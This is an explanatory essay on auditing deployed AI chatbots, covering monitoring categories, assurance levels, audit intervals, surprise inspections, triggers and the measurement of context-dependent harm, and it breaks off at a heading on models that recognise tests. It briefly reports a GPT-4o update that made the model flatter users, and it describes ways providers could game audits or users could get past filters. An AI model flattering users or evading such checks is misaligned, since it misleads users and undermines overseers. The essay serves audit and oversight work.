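Choosing a comparison is harder for Juniper. It might do worse than a school counsellor, better than a rival chatbot, and either better or worse than no help. The auditors should say which comparison they are making, because a counsellor with a three-month waiting list may not be a realistic alternative.

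### Checking for gaps with NIST's categories

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring after release into six categories, which auditors can use to check whether they have missed something.

| Category | What it measures | A question about Juniper |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does it still answer the old test messages well? |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Does the crisis filter keep working when traffic peaks at night? |
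| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do teenagers treat it as a counsellor? |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Can a user avoid the filter by calling self-harm fiction? |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines | Does it meet the rules on children's data? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Do its users see less of their friends? |

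Juniper's first auditors asked about functionality, security and compliance, but not about human factors or large-scale impacts, where most of the new risk lies.

An audit that fills every row isn't necessarily thorough. The NIST report lists more gaps and barriers for human factors than for any other category, which Rao and colleagues think may be a sign that researchers have neglected it. Vadlamani and colleagues, who turn the six categories into six kinds of audit, say that there are no good benchmarks for human interaction with AI and that it isn't clear where to start. The NIST report also covers only AI systems and whatever interacts with them directly, so it leaves out broader social indicators, such as whether teenagers in general have become lonelier.

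### Revising the risk estimate

The auditors can now update a simple version of the risk formula to estimate how many teenagers each week are in serious distress, get a bad response from Juniper, and have nobody else who notices.

| Term | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Teenage users each week | 60,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share in serious distress | 0.5% | 1% |
| Chance of a bad response | 2% | 5% |
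| Chance that nobody else notices | 50% | 60% |
| Expected cases each week | 3 | 300 |

The 1% comes from the logs and the filter check, since 2.8% of 360,000 teenagers is about 10,000. The 60% is little more than a guess based on interviews.

When the auditors run the long conversations on an archived copy of last year's system, it also handles 5% of them badly. The first audit should therefore have estimated 7.5 cases a week instead of 3. The true increase is fortyfold, and the rest of the hundredfold rise in the estimate comes from correcting the first audit's mistake. Without knowing this, Juniper's maker might spend months looking for a fault in the memory feature.

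The auditors should also publish a range. If the chance of a bad response is between 3% and 8%, and the chance that nobody else notices is between 30% and 80%, there could be 90 to 640 cases a week. Even the lowest figure is 12 times the corrected estimate for the previous year.

### Stating a conclusion that can expire

The second auditors conclude that Juniper remains acceptably safe for adults, but that the evidence no longer supports this conclusion for teenagers who seek emotional support. They limit the conclusion to Juniper's own app and specify the model version, filter settings and memory feature it covers. They also give the conclusion an expiry date and list changes that would make it expire sooner.

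Conditions are useful only if somebody checks them. A dynamic safety case does this by tying parts of the written argument to measurements that its owners keep updating. When a measurement crosses a limit set in advance, they have to reopen the argument. In this example, the first auditors could have written:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Juniper is acceptably safe for general use with its current safeguards |
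| Assumption | Fewer than 5% of weekly users are under 18 |
| Indicator | Estimated share of weekly users under 18, corrected for labelling errors |
| Threshold | 5% |

If the teenage share rose steadily from 3% to 20% over the year, it would have crossed the threshold after about six weeks, and the auditors could have run the long conversations more than ten months earlier.

This method has precedents in transport. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. The standard requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold attached to a claim in the safety case. Companies must also record which configuration of the product each measurement came from.

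Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes, while leading indicators track signs of possible future harm, such as unexpected activations of a car's fail-safe system. UL 4600 doesn't allow companies to rely on lagging indicators alone. For Juniper, the share of teenage users is a leading indicator, and the number of confirmed injuries is a lagging one.

When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company should look for the cause and respond. A car company might revise the safety case, update the software, lower the cars' speed, keep them out of certain areas or take the whole fleet off the road. Juniper's maker could switch off memory for younger users while it investigates.

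A claim can be false even if its indicator stays within the limit. If the teenage share stayed at 3% but those teenagers became far more dependent on Juniper, the indicator in the table would not change. Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If serious harm occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator, the company needs better indicators.

Indicators also create incentives. Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it for control. If crossing 5% triggers an expensive audit, Juniper's maker has a reason to prefer age software that misses teenagers. The auditors should therefore test that software themselves.

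Lee and colleagues apply the same idea to AI updates. After each update, the developer must show that it followed its change process, that the indicators are within their limits, and that the new version shows no statistically significant decline in safety. The last requirement is weak because a small test can easily miss a real decline. Elsewhere they use a stronger requirement, that the developer show with a stated level of confidence that any worsening is smaller than a preset limit.

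### How much access auditors need

How much others can rely on an audit depends partly on what the company let the auditors see. Black-box access only lets auditors send inputs and read outputs, white-box access lets them examine everything inside the model, and grey-box access lies in between. Brundage and colleagues use these types of access to help define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), in which higher levels justify more confidence in the audit's conclusion.

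| Level | Access | Can detect | Can't detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off, and a little non-public information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and basic safeguard failures | Abilities that are hard to bring out, or intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and policies that staff don't follow | Problems in areas not sampled, or sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
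| AAL-3 | White-box access and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, or compromised hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, and inspections of sites at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

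Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". An AAL-1 audit takes from a few weeks to a few months, and an AAL-2 audit takes months at least. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and thought the developers of the most advanced systems should soon aim for AAL-2.

At AAL-1, Juniper's auditors could run both the old messages and the long conversations, but they would largely have to rely on the maker for the number of teenagers who use it. At AAL-2, they could reproduce some of the maker's own tests, compare its incident records with what staff tell them, and confirm that the audited system is the one the public uses. These checks would probably reveal a badly designed filter, unless the maker was determined to hide it.

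The levels mainly concern how well auditors can check the company. Brundage and colleagues list interviews with its staff, but not with teenagers, parents or schools. An AAL-1 audit with a good survey of teenagers might therefore reveal more about emotional dependence than an AAL-3 audit without one. It would make sense to choose the level of access and the amount of outside research separately for each claim.

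Auditors may not get the access they ask for. Juniper's maker might refuse to provide the sample of unflagged conversations, citing users' privacy. The auditors could offer to read them on site, or ask for only those from users who consented. If the maker still refuses without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues think the auditors should count the refusal against the maker in their findings, as auditing standards in other fields allow.

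## How often to audit and what should trigger an early audit

Auditors could return to a deployed model on fixed dates, after particular events or at random. They could also collect data continuously between visits. Each method suits some kinds of change better than others, and a provider could game each in its own way.

| Method | Catches | Misses | How a provider could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
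| Fixed interval | Slow changes that nobody reports | Problems that come and go between audits | Tighten safeguards before each audit and loosen them afterwards |
| Event-triggered audit | Announced changes and serious incidents | Changes that produce no signal | Split a big update into small ones, or keep a measurement just under the limit |
| Random inspection | Habits that a provider would hide before a planned visit | Short lapses between visits | Delay access until staff have fixed the problem |
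| Continuous monitoring | Sudden changes in anything the logs record | Harm that leaves no trace in the logs | Change what the logs record or how software counts it |

An auditor who tested ChatGPT on one day every six months would have had about a 1 in 60 chance of testing it in the three days before OpenAI began reversing a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Continuous monitoring with the right questions could have caught the flattery within hours. It would probably not have shown whether users had become lonelier over the year, but a repeated survey could measure that.

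### Matching the schedule to the speed of change

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as it changes:

- Governance, safety culture, security and incident response usually change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth once or twice a year.
- Training runs, releases and incidents happen at particular times, so each could trigger a review of whether staff applied the company's controls and made reasonable decisions.
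- API behaviour, configuration and patterns of use can change daily, so software would monitor them continuously and raise an alert when they depart from what the auditors approved.

A yearly audit might find that a company has a good rule for testing new filters. A review after a release could check whether staff followed the rule for that release, and monitoring could show whether the filter was still running a month later. A lead auditor would combine the evidence from all three. Brundage and colleagues say the schedule should also depend on how much a change affects risk and how uncertain the auditors are.

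The scheme lists patterns of user behaviour among the fast-changing things to monitor. This suits sudden trends, such as people using Grok to digitally undress others, but not emotional reliance, which auditors can detect only by following users over time.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models, argues instead that certificates need not be renewed regularly because AI capabilities advance so quickly, presumably meaning that newer models will soon replace the certified ones. It still calls for routine inspections and periodic tests of deployed models, more often for riskier models. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether certificates should expire on a fixed date. A fixed date seems more useful for products, which can stay in use through several changes of model.

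### A simple formula for the interval

Suppose that each audit costs C, that material changes arrive at an average rate of λ a year, and that each change causes losses of h a year until an audit finds it. If auditors return every T years, they carry out 1/T audits a year, which cost C/T. A change is equally likely to happen at any point between two audits, so it goes undetected for T/2 years on average and costs hT/2. This gives:

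**yearly cost = C/T + λhT/2**

Auditing more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + λh/2, equals zero:

**T = √(2C/λh)**

In an invented example, an audit costs $1 million, two material changes happen a year, and each causes losses of $4 million a year until auditors find it. The best interval is then √(2/8), or half a year, at which audits and undetected changes each cost $2 million a year.

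Nobody knows λ or h very well, but the interval doesn't have to be exact. Auditing every three months or once a year would raise the total cost from $4 million to $5 million. Because of the square root, overestimating h fourfold only halves the interval.

Audits also miss things. If each audit finds a change with probability p, the change survives an average of 1/p − 1 audits before one finds it. It therefore goes undetected for T/2 + T(1/p − 1) years, or T(1/p − 1/2), and the best interval becomes:

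**T = √(C/(λh(1/p − 1/2)))**

If p is 0.5 in the same example, auditors should return about every 3.5 months.

This assumes that every audit has an independent 50% chance of finding each change. Suppose instead that the tests always find half of the changes and never find the other half, perhaps because they contain no long conversations. Running them more often wouldn't help with the second half. The best interval for the changes they can find would be about 8.5 months, and the auditors should probably spend the money they save on better tests.

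The formula also assumes that the provider fixes a problem as soon as the auditors return. If the auditors take two months and the provider takes another month to fix what they find, the delay adds $2 million a year to the losses, however often audits take place. Once audits are frequent enough, faster repairs are worth more than extra audits.

The formula's most serious weakness is that it treats harm as a steady loss that stops once somebody finds the cause. If a change creates a 0.1% chance each year of a $4 billion disaster, the expected loss is again $4 million a year, so the formula still gives six months. But auditors can't measure such a small probability reliably, and if the true probability were 1%, the interval would be under two months.

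Some harm is irreversible. An audit a week after a company published a dangerous model's weights would come too late, so auditors would have to check the model before release. Balancing average yearly costs makes little sense for a catastrophe that could kill much of humanity, because there may be no later years in which to make up for the loss.

### Surprise inspections

A provider can also plan around fixed dates. It could loosen an expensive filter the day after each audit and restore it the day before the next, and the auditors would never see the weaker version. If audits happened at random times instead, twice a year on average, the chance of at least one in any given year would be about 86%.

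Random audits can take longer to catch a change than fixed ones, because the gaps between them are uneven and a change is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. If audits are equally likely at any moment and average one every six months, a change goes undetected for six months on average. With fixed audits every six months, the average is three months, provided that the company doesn't time its changes to avoid them.

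Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) analysed this trade-off mathematically in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low, and the firm can make high quality more likely through effort that nobody else can see. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. A regulator can pay to inspect the firm and publish the result, which gives the regulator information and the firm a reason to make an effort.

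Random inspections at a constant rate are best when the main aim is to keep the firm working hard. If the main aim is to learn about quality, fixed dates are best, because an inspection soon after the last one would reveal little new information.

The firm keeps making a full effort only if this condition holds at every moment:

**average of e^(−(r + s)W) ≥ k(r + s)/s**

Here W is the wait until the next inspection, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits, s is how quickly quality changes, and k is the cost of effort. The left side is larger when the next inspection is likely to come soon.

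One of the paper's numerical examples uses r = 0.1, s = 1 and k = 0.5, so the right side is 0.55. With time in years, fixed inspections have to come at least every 0.54 years, or about 1.84 times a year. Random inspections need to average only 1.34 a year, about a quarter fewer. The firm is most tempted to relax just after a fixed inspection, so fixed inspections have to be frequent enough to deter it then, which is more often than necessary the rest of the time.

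When both aims matter, the best policy can combine the two methods. The regulator leaves each firm alone for a while after an inspection, then inspects some firms immediately and the others at random times. In the same example, the regulator waits about two months, then inspects just under a quarter of the firms immediately and the rest at a rate of 1.34 a year.

The best inspection schedule differs in other models because their assumptions differ. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) finds that fixed dates are best when effort mainly brings success sooner, and random dates are best when it mainly delays failure. Most safety work is meant to prevent failures, so this result favours random audit dates. But *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that predictable inspections are best in a model where the regulator also wants firms to report their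 own violations, with inspections suspended while a firm reports that it isn't complying.

AI auditors could rely more on fixed audit dates if providers reliably reported their own problems. But OpenAI and Mistral both gave less notice of retiring models than they had promised in their policies, which casts doubt on whether providers would.

Varas and colleagues cite a field experiment in which random workplace inspections in the United States reduced injury rates by 9.4% compared with uninspected firms. This is decent evidence that inspections can improve safety. It doesn't show that surprise inspections work better than announced ones, because the comparison group had neither.

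The model by Varas and colleagues also assumes that an inspection reveals quality perfectly, which no AI audit does. A full audit takes weeks or months and requires the company's cooperation, so it can't really be a surprise. Auditors could announce the full audit and do small random checks between visits. They could test the product from ordinary customer accounts, or pick a random past date and ask for that day's filter settings and logs. Checking past records would discourage companies from loosening filters between audits, as long as they couldn't alter the records afterwards.

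### What nuclear plants and medicines can teach auditors

Besides routine inspections, many nuclear plants have a much broader periodic safety review. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), this review typically happens every ten years. A draft revision, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, gives ten reasons for this interval. Several concern the world outside the plant, such as new scientific knowledge, major accidents elsewhere, and changes in the natural environment, industry or population nearby.

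A plant built in open countryside could have a town and a chemical factory beside it thirty years later. Even if its reactor still works exactly as designed, an accident could hurt more people, and a fire at the factory could threaten the plant. The review compares the plant with current safety standards as well as those in force when it opened. The review also checks for anything foreseeable that could make the plant unsafe before the next review.

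AI auditors could copy these features, along with the draft's advice not to base the interval on refuelling, even when the operator periodically replaces whole reactor modules. By the same reasoning, replacing the model behind a chatbot shouldn't postpone the next full audit of the product. Otherwise, a company that released a new model every five months could indefinitely put off an audit due every six months.

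The ten-year interval is too long for AI models. The draft allows up to three years to complete a review, and an AI provider may have retired the model by then. The setting in which a chatbot is used is also harder to map than a nuclear plant's neighbourhood, because people all over the world can use the chatbot or build tools for it. The plant's operator carries out the review under a regulator's supervision, so it isn't a third-party audit.

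Some countries regulate nuclear plants continuously instead of relying on periodic reviews. According to the Electric Power Research Institute's page *Periodic Safety Reviews (PSRs)*, the US nuclear regulator concluded that its existing process already achieves the aims of periodic reviews. That process includes thorough reviews before a plant opens, while it runs and before any extension of its life. Under the IAEA draft, such alternatives are acceptable if they are broad, frequent and rigorous enough. An AI company that wanted to replace full audits with monitoring would have to meet a similar standard, and logs alone wouldn't meet it.

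Medicines are reviewed on a more suitable timescale. The EU's directive on human medicines, first adopted in 2001, set a default schedule for periodic safety update reports, in which a manufacturer reassesses a drug's benefits and risks using everything learned since the last report. These reports are due every six months for the drug's first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that, and also whenever a regulator asks for one. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews new data on approved drugs every six to 12 months, according to *Certified Safe*.

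The manufacturer has to do this even if the drug hasn't changed, because doctors may have started giving it to older patients or combining it with newer drugs. For many medical devices, the EU's 2017 regulation also requires manufacturers to estimate the number and characteristics of the people who use the device. A similar rule would have required Juniper's maker to look for its teenage users.

Medicine regulators can review a drug less often over time because it stays chemically the same and experience with it accumulates. Anderljung and colleagues suggest something similar for AI models whose risks are uncertain at first, which could be reclassified as not posing severe risk after perhaps 12 months of monitoring without clear evidence of it. Relaxing scrutiny over time is less safe for AI than for drugs, because a new scaffold in the thirteenth month could make the earlier evidence obsolete.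 AI auditors could audit a stable product less often but return to frequent audits after any material change.

An audit schedule could also depend on use instead of time. Varas and colleagues mention aircraft checks that US rules require every 400 to 600 flight hours. If auditors returned after every 120 million uses of an AI system (an invented figure), they would come once a year at 10 million uses a month and twice a year at 20 million. A product that suddenly became popular would automatically get an earlier audit.

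### When a certificate should lapse

A certificate can remain in force for months after it stops being accurate. To avoid this, Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which the company keeps its record of the certificate's assumptions up to date and warns the auditors of planned changes. After a material change, the auditors flag or downgrade the certificate until they have completed a review. Information security certification already works in a similar way, since certified organisations have to maintain their controls and correct weaknesses as conditions change.

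It is hard to decide which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors lack the established thresholds that financial auditors use. Anderljung and colleagues noted in a footnote that someone would have to define more precisely which "large" updates call for a new risk assessment.

Company rules can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider's promise to repeat its risk assessments when they meet "pre-defined thresholds", for example if operating conditions change or a hazard occurs often. These are sensible triggers, but the promise doesn't specify how much conditions must change or how often the hazard must occur, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had broken it.

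One solution is to call a change material if it could reverse the audit's conclusion. Suppose auditors estimate expected harm at $100,000 a month and consider anything up to $150,000 acceptable. Any combination of changes that raises expected harm by more than 50% is then material. If the number of uses grows by 30% and the share of uses that are hazardous grows by 20%, expected harm rises by 56%, although neither change would be material alone.

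Increases in expected harm should always be measured from the last audit, not the last update, because nine updates that each add 5% compound to a 55% increase.

This definition also means that a system that barely passes needs a lower threshold than one that passes easily. It works less well for harms that auditors can't quantify. For these, auditors and the provider could agree on warning signs in advance, such as a given rise in a dependence score among long-term users.

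### Society sends no notice

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini argues for repeating an audit when the provider changes the model, not only at fixed intervals, because the provider controls when audit evidence goes out of date. A yearly audit could be out of date after a week if the provider replaced the model, or still accurate after 11 months if it didn't. Facchini wants companies that use a model to commission a new audit when they see a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed technical fingerprint. He also wants providers to be required to announce changes and to state in every API response which version produced it.

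The argument works best for tests like Facchini's, whose results don't depend on who else uses the model. Even so, the documents he read gave dates for retirements and redirects but not for OpenAI's occasional infrastructure changes. Auditors who waited for an announcement would miss those changes, so they would also need tests that detect them.

Many changes in risk happen without any action by the provider. Teenagers may start using a homework tool as a counsellor, for example, or users may stop checking its answers. Companies don't announce these changes, often because nobody decided to make them. Auditors therefore have to find measurable signs of such changes, and keep a fixed audit date in case the signs miss one.

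The limits in this table are invented, and auditors would need to set different ones for each product.

| What might change | Signal | Limit for an early audit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Weekly users | Double the number at the last audit |
| Type of user | Estimated share in each age group | Any vulnerable group's share doubles |
| Uses | Share of conversations on a sensitive topic | Triples within a month |
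| Reliance | Dependence scores in a fixed panel of users | Rise by 0.2 standard deviations |
| Served model | Retirement notice, redirect or change-detection test | Any confirmed change of model |
| Tools | Success on private dangerous tasks with the best public scaffold | Rises by 10 percentage points |
| Attacks | Success rate of newly published attacks | Above 5% |
| Incidents | Confirmed serious harm from this product or a similar one | One case |
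| Outside defences | Time that platforms take to remove harmful images | Doubles |
| Missing data | Time since the provider last supplied its figures | More than 14 days |

Under the last row, a provider can't avoid an audit by withholding bad numbers. Auditors can measure some of the other signals without relying on the provider, by testing new attacks, surveying users and timing how long images take to be removed. They should probably give these signals more weight than figures the provider could manipulate.

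### Dealing with false alarms

Auditors who track many signals will get many false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they check eight signals every week and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. They would get about four false alarms a year. If two material changes happen a year and the signals detect 80% of them, fewer than three in ten alarms would be real. Starting a $1 million audit after every alarm would cost nearly $6 million a year.

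A cheaper approach is to respond in stages. After an alarm, the auditors could first spend $20,000 repeating the measurement and looking for an innocent explanation, such as new software for estimating users' ages. If this check dismisses 90% of false alarms and 10% of real ones, the auditors will carry out about 1.9 full audits a year, more than three-quarters of them for a real change. They will catch 72% of material changes early.

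Stricter limits would reduce false alarms further but miss more real changes. It makes sense to tolerate many more false alarms for a possible catastrophe than for a small rise in bad advice. If a catastrophe is possible, the provider may also need to restrict the system during the quick check. Auditors should record the alarms they dismiss. If several later turn out to have been real, the quick check is dismissing alarms too easily.

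Good triggers can justify a longer fixed interval. In the earlier example, two material changes a year made six months the best interval. If triggers catch 72% of them early, only 0.56 a year remain for the scheduled audits to find, and the formula gives an interval of about 11 months. But the remaining changes either produced no signal or were dismissed after the quick check. A yearly audit that only repeated the monitoring tests would probably miss them again, so auditors should spend much of their time looking for changes that nobody had thought to measure.

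## Why risks that depend on the setting are hard to measure

Even auditors who return at the right time may not be able to tell how much harm an AI system is doing. The harm may happen somewhere they can't see, or too rarely to appear in a test. If they find it, they may not know whether the system caused it.

### Harm outside the model

In March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that *AI safety is not a model property*. One of their examples is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The text is harmless, and the danger is in the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a company would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Testing the model alone can't show how much phishing it will lead to, because that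 depends on who sends the emails and how good the recipients' filters are.

Disinformation raises the same problem. Someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. The essay cites research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false information did.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse, and they allow exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so a model should refuse to make it. They also think it makes sense to study models when the worry is that people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting, a position closer to theirs than the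 two papers' titles suggest.

A better reply for an auditor is that a model's capabilities still limit what it can do in any setting. A model that can't write working code won't help anyone write malware, however many criminals use it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something similar, since they want red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to warn early of what attackers could soon do, so that others can prepare defences.

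This limit is least informative about the models that people worry about most. If a model can't do something dangerous even with the best available tools, an auditor can rule out a class of harm until the tools improve. If it can, the harm might range from none to disastrous, and the auditor has to study the setting to find out.

### One result with several causes

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, has repeatedly tested whether leading chatbots repeat false claims from the news. Its audits are among the few that cover more than a year, so they illustrate well how hard it is to explain a trend.

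According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time in August 2025. Over the same year, their rate of declining to answer fell from 31% to 0%. NewsGuard's broader failure rate, which also counts refusals as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. The other rows of this table follow from these figures.

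| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Failed, counting refusals | 49% | 35% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots' refusal rate fell by 31 percentage points, while their rate of false answers rose by 17 points and their rate of correct answers by 14. Among the answers they did give, the share that were false rose by about a third, much less than the near doubling in NewsGuard's headline.

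NewsGuard blames web search, saying that once chatbots began searching the web, they stopped refusing to answer but also picked up falsehoods that propagandists had planted there. It has some evidence for this. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* describes the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that publish material for AI systems to find. Six of the ten chatbots repeated a story from the network about a Moldovan politician. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites in March 2025, but then began citing its social media posts.

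But web search can't fully explain the results. Perplexity already relied on web search in August 2024, when it debunked every false claim in the test. A year later, it repeated false claims 47% of the time. Mistral's chatbot repeated them 37% of the time in both years. In any one audit, every chatbot is tested on the same claims, so a difficult month for news can't by itself explain why Perplexity got so much worse and Mistral's chatbot didn't.

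The claims NewsGuard tests change from one audit to the next because it takes them from current news. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a broad failure rate of 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July. The rate then rose to 35% in August. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes June's high rate to a surge of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran. A swing of 15 points in a month makes it hard to interpret a change over a year.

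The samples are also small. NewsGuard tests each chatbot on ten false claims and asks about each claim in three ways, which gives only 30 answers per chatbot (Euronews, 2025). Claude's rate of 10% in August 2025 came from three of those answers. And if a claim is unusually convincing, many chatbots will get it wrong, so 300 answers about ten claims provide much less evidence than 300 answers about 300 claims.

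NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a false claim rate of just over 28%. The drop from 35% may reflect an improvement or an easier set of claims. The public summary of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) doesn't give a rate.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, because companies use its data to train AI models and build guardrails for them. This gives NewsGuard a reason to prefer alarming headlines, but it doesn't make its results wrong.

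Auditors could separate some of these causes by asking a chatbot the same questions on the same day, with web search on and with it off. The news, the questions and the model would be identical, so any consistent difference would come from search. To measure the effect of corrections, they could ask questions before and after a fact-checker publishes one. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, did this with its own articles and found that several models gave it misinformation both before and after publication.

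Auditors can also trace each error to its cause. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about that day's BBC News stories, then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of them, the chatbot hadn't found a relevant source, and in 33% it had answered from a source on the same topic that gave different facts. When a chatbot found the right source, it nearly always answered correctly. The exact shares may be off because other language models did the sorting, but the results suggest that search was the main problem.

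None of this shows whether people would be better informed without chatbots, which requires a comparison group. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a joint experiment with NewsGuard that used search engines as the comparison. The researchers asked 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them and failed less often than ordinary search results. The AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often.

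The two standards differed slightly. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false claim at all, while a search engine passed if even one relevant link on its first page was accurate. This makes the chatbots' better result more impressive. The comparison covers only what appeared on the screen, not what readers believed afterwards.

An audit can also alter what it measures. After NPR sent the failed queries to Microsoft, those queries stopped producing AI summaries. An auditor who reran them would find an improvement even if Microsoft had changed nothing else.

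### Failures too rare to find

A system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure may still fail quite often in use. To see how often, an auditor can look for the failure rate p at which n tests would all come out clean only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

If an auditor runs 10,000 tests and finds no failures, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion similar uses would produce 300,000 failures. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million tests with no failures.

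A system that fails once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row, but it would still fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

The best response is to test mostly where failures are likely. If one use in 10,000 is hazardous, for example, a random sample of 10,000 uses would contain about one hazardous use. Seeing no failures in that sample would limit the failure rate only to 300,000 in a billion uses. An auditor who instead tests 10,000 hazardous requests and sees no failures can put the limit at 3 in 10,000 hazardous uses, or 30 in a billion of all uses.

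This works only if the auditor knows how common hazardous uses are and can write requests like the real ones. Test writers usually choose prompts to expose weaknesses rather than drawing them at random from real use. For each claim, NewsGuard uses a neutral prompt, one that assumes the claim is true and one that tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Google complained to NPR that the questions in NPR's experiment were "rare" and did not represent normal use.

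In a hypothetical example, a chatbot fails on 5% of neutral prompts, 20% of leading ones and 50% of malicious ones. The failure rate in an audit with equal numbers of each type would be 25%. If 95% of real prompts are neutral, 4% are leading and 1% are malicious, the failure rate in real use is about 6%. An auditor with usage data can calculate this rate by multiplying each type's failure rate by its share of real prompts and adding the results.

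Tests can also make a system look better than it is. Suzgun and Zou found that the chatbots answered about 90% of questions correctly in five of the six regional services but only 79% in the Hindi service, a gap that an audit in English would have missed. Four leading models got 88–96% of ordinary questions right, but when the researchers added a small factual error to each question, GPT-5 fell to 19% and Grok 4 to 70%. Real users often misremember names and details, so they may get worse answers than a tester who writes careful questions.

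Attackers don't use a system at random. Someone who gets past a safeguard in 3 of every 10,000 attempts has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

### Results that arrive late

Some questions require an experiment with people, and the models tested may be out of date by the time it ends. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, of whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work that could also be used to make a virus.

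The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One could use the internet but no chatbots. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks, such as growing cells and producing a harmless virus. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use.

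The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval ran from about a quarter of the success rate without chatbots to 2.6 times that rate.

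Chatbots may have helped slightly. In the chatbot group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and more of the chatbot group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

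The trial fills part of a gap that Narayanan and Kapoor identified. They criticised an OpenAI study of biological threats for measuring only whether people could find information, when a bioterrorist would also need a laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues measured whether people could do the laboratory work, but they provided the laboratory, so their trial can't show whether AI would help anyone obtain one.

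The paper came out on 18 February 2026, six months after the trial ended. By then, the companies had released newer models, and NewsGuard had already tested ChatGPT-5.2. Because the trial used older models, it could not establish whether the models of February 2026 help beginners. The answer could change even for the older models, because people may become better at using them, as Hong and colleagues note.

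An auditor can reduce the delay by keeping such a trial going. The tasks, success criteria and laboratory are already in place, so researchers could add a new group whenever a much better model appears. They should also keep recruiting people who use only the internet, because online guides and search engines improve too. A larger trial would also help. If 6.6% of people succeed without chatbots, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with the usual two-sided test. Recording intermediate steps costs less than enlarging the trial and gives useful results even when few people finish.

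### Models that recognise a test

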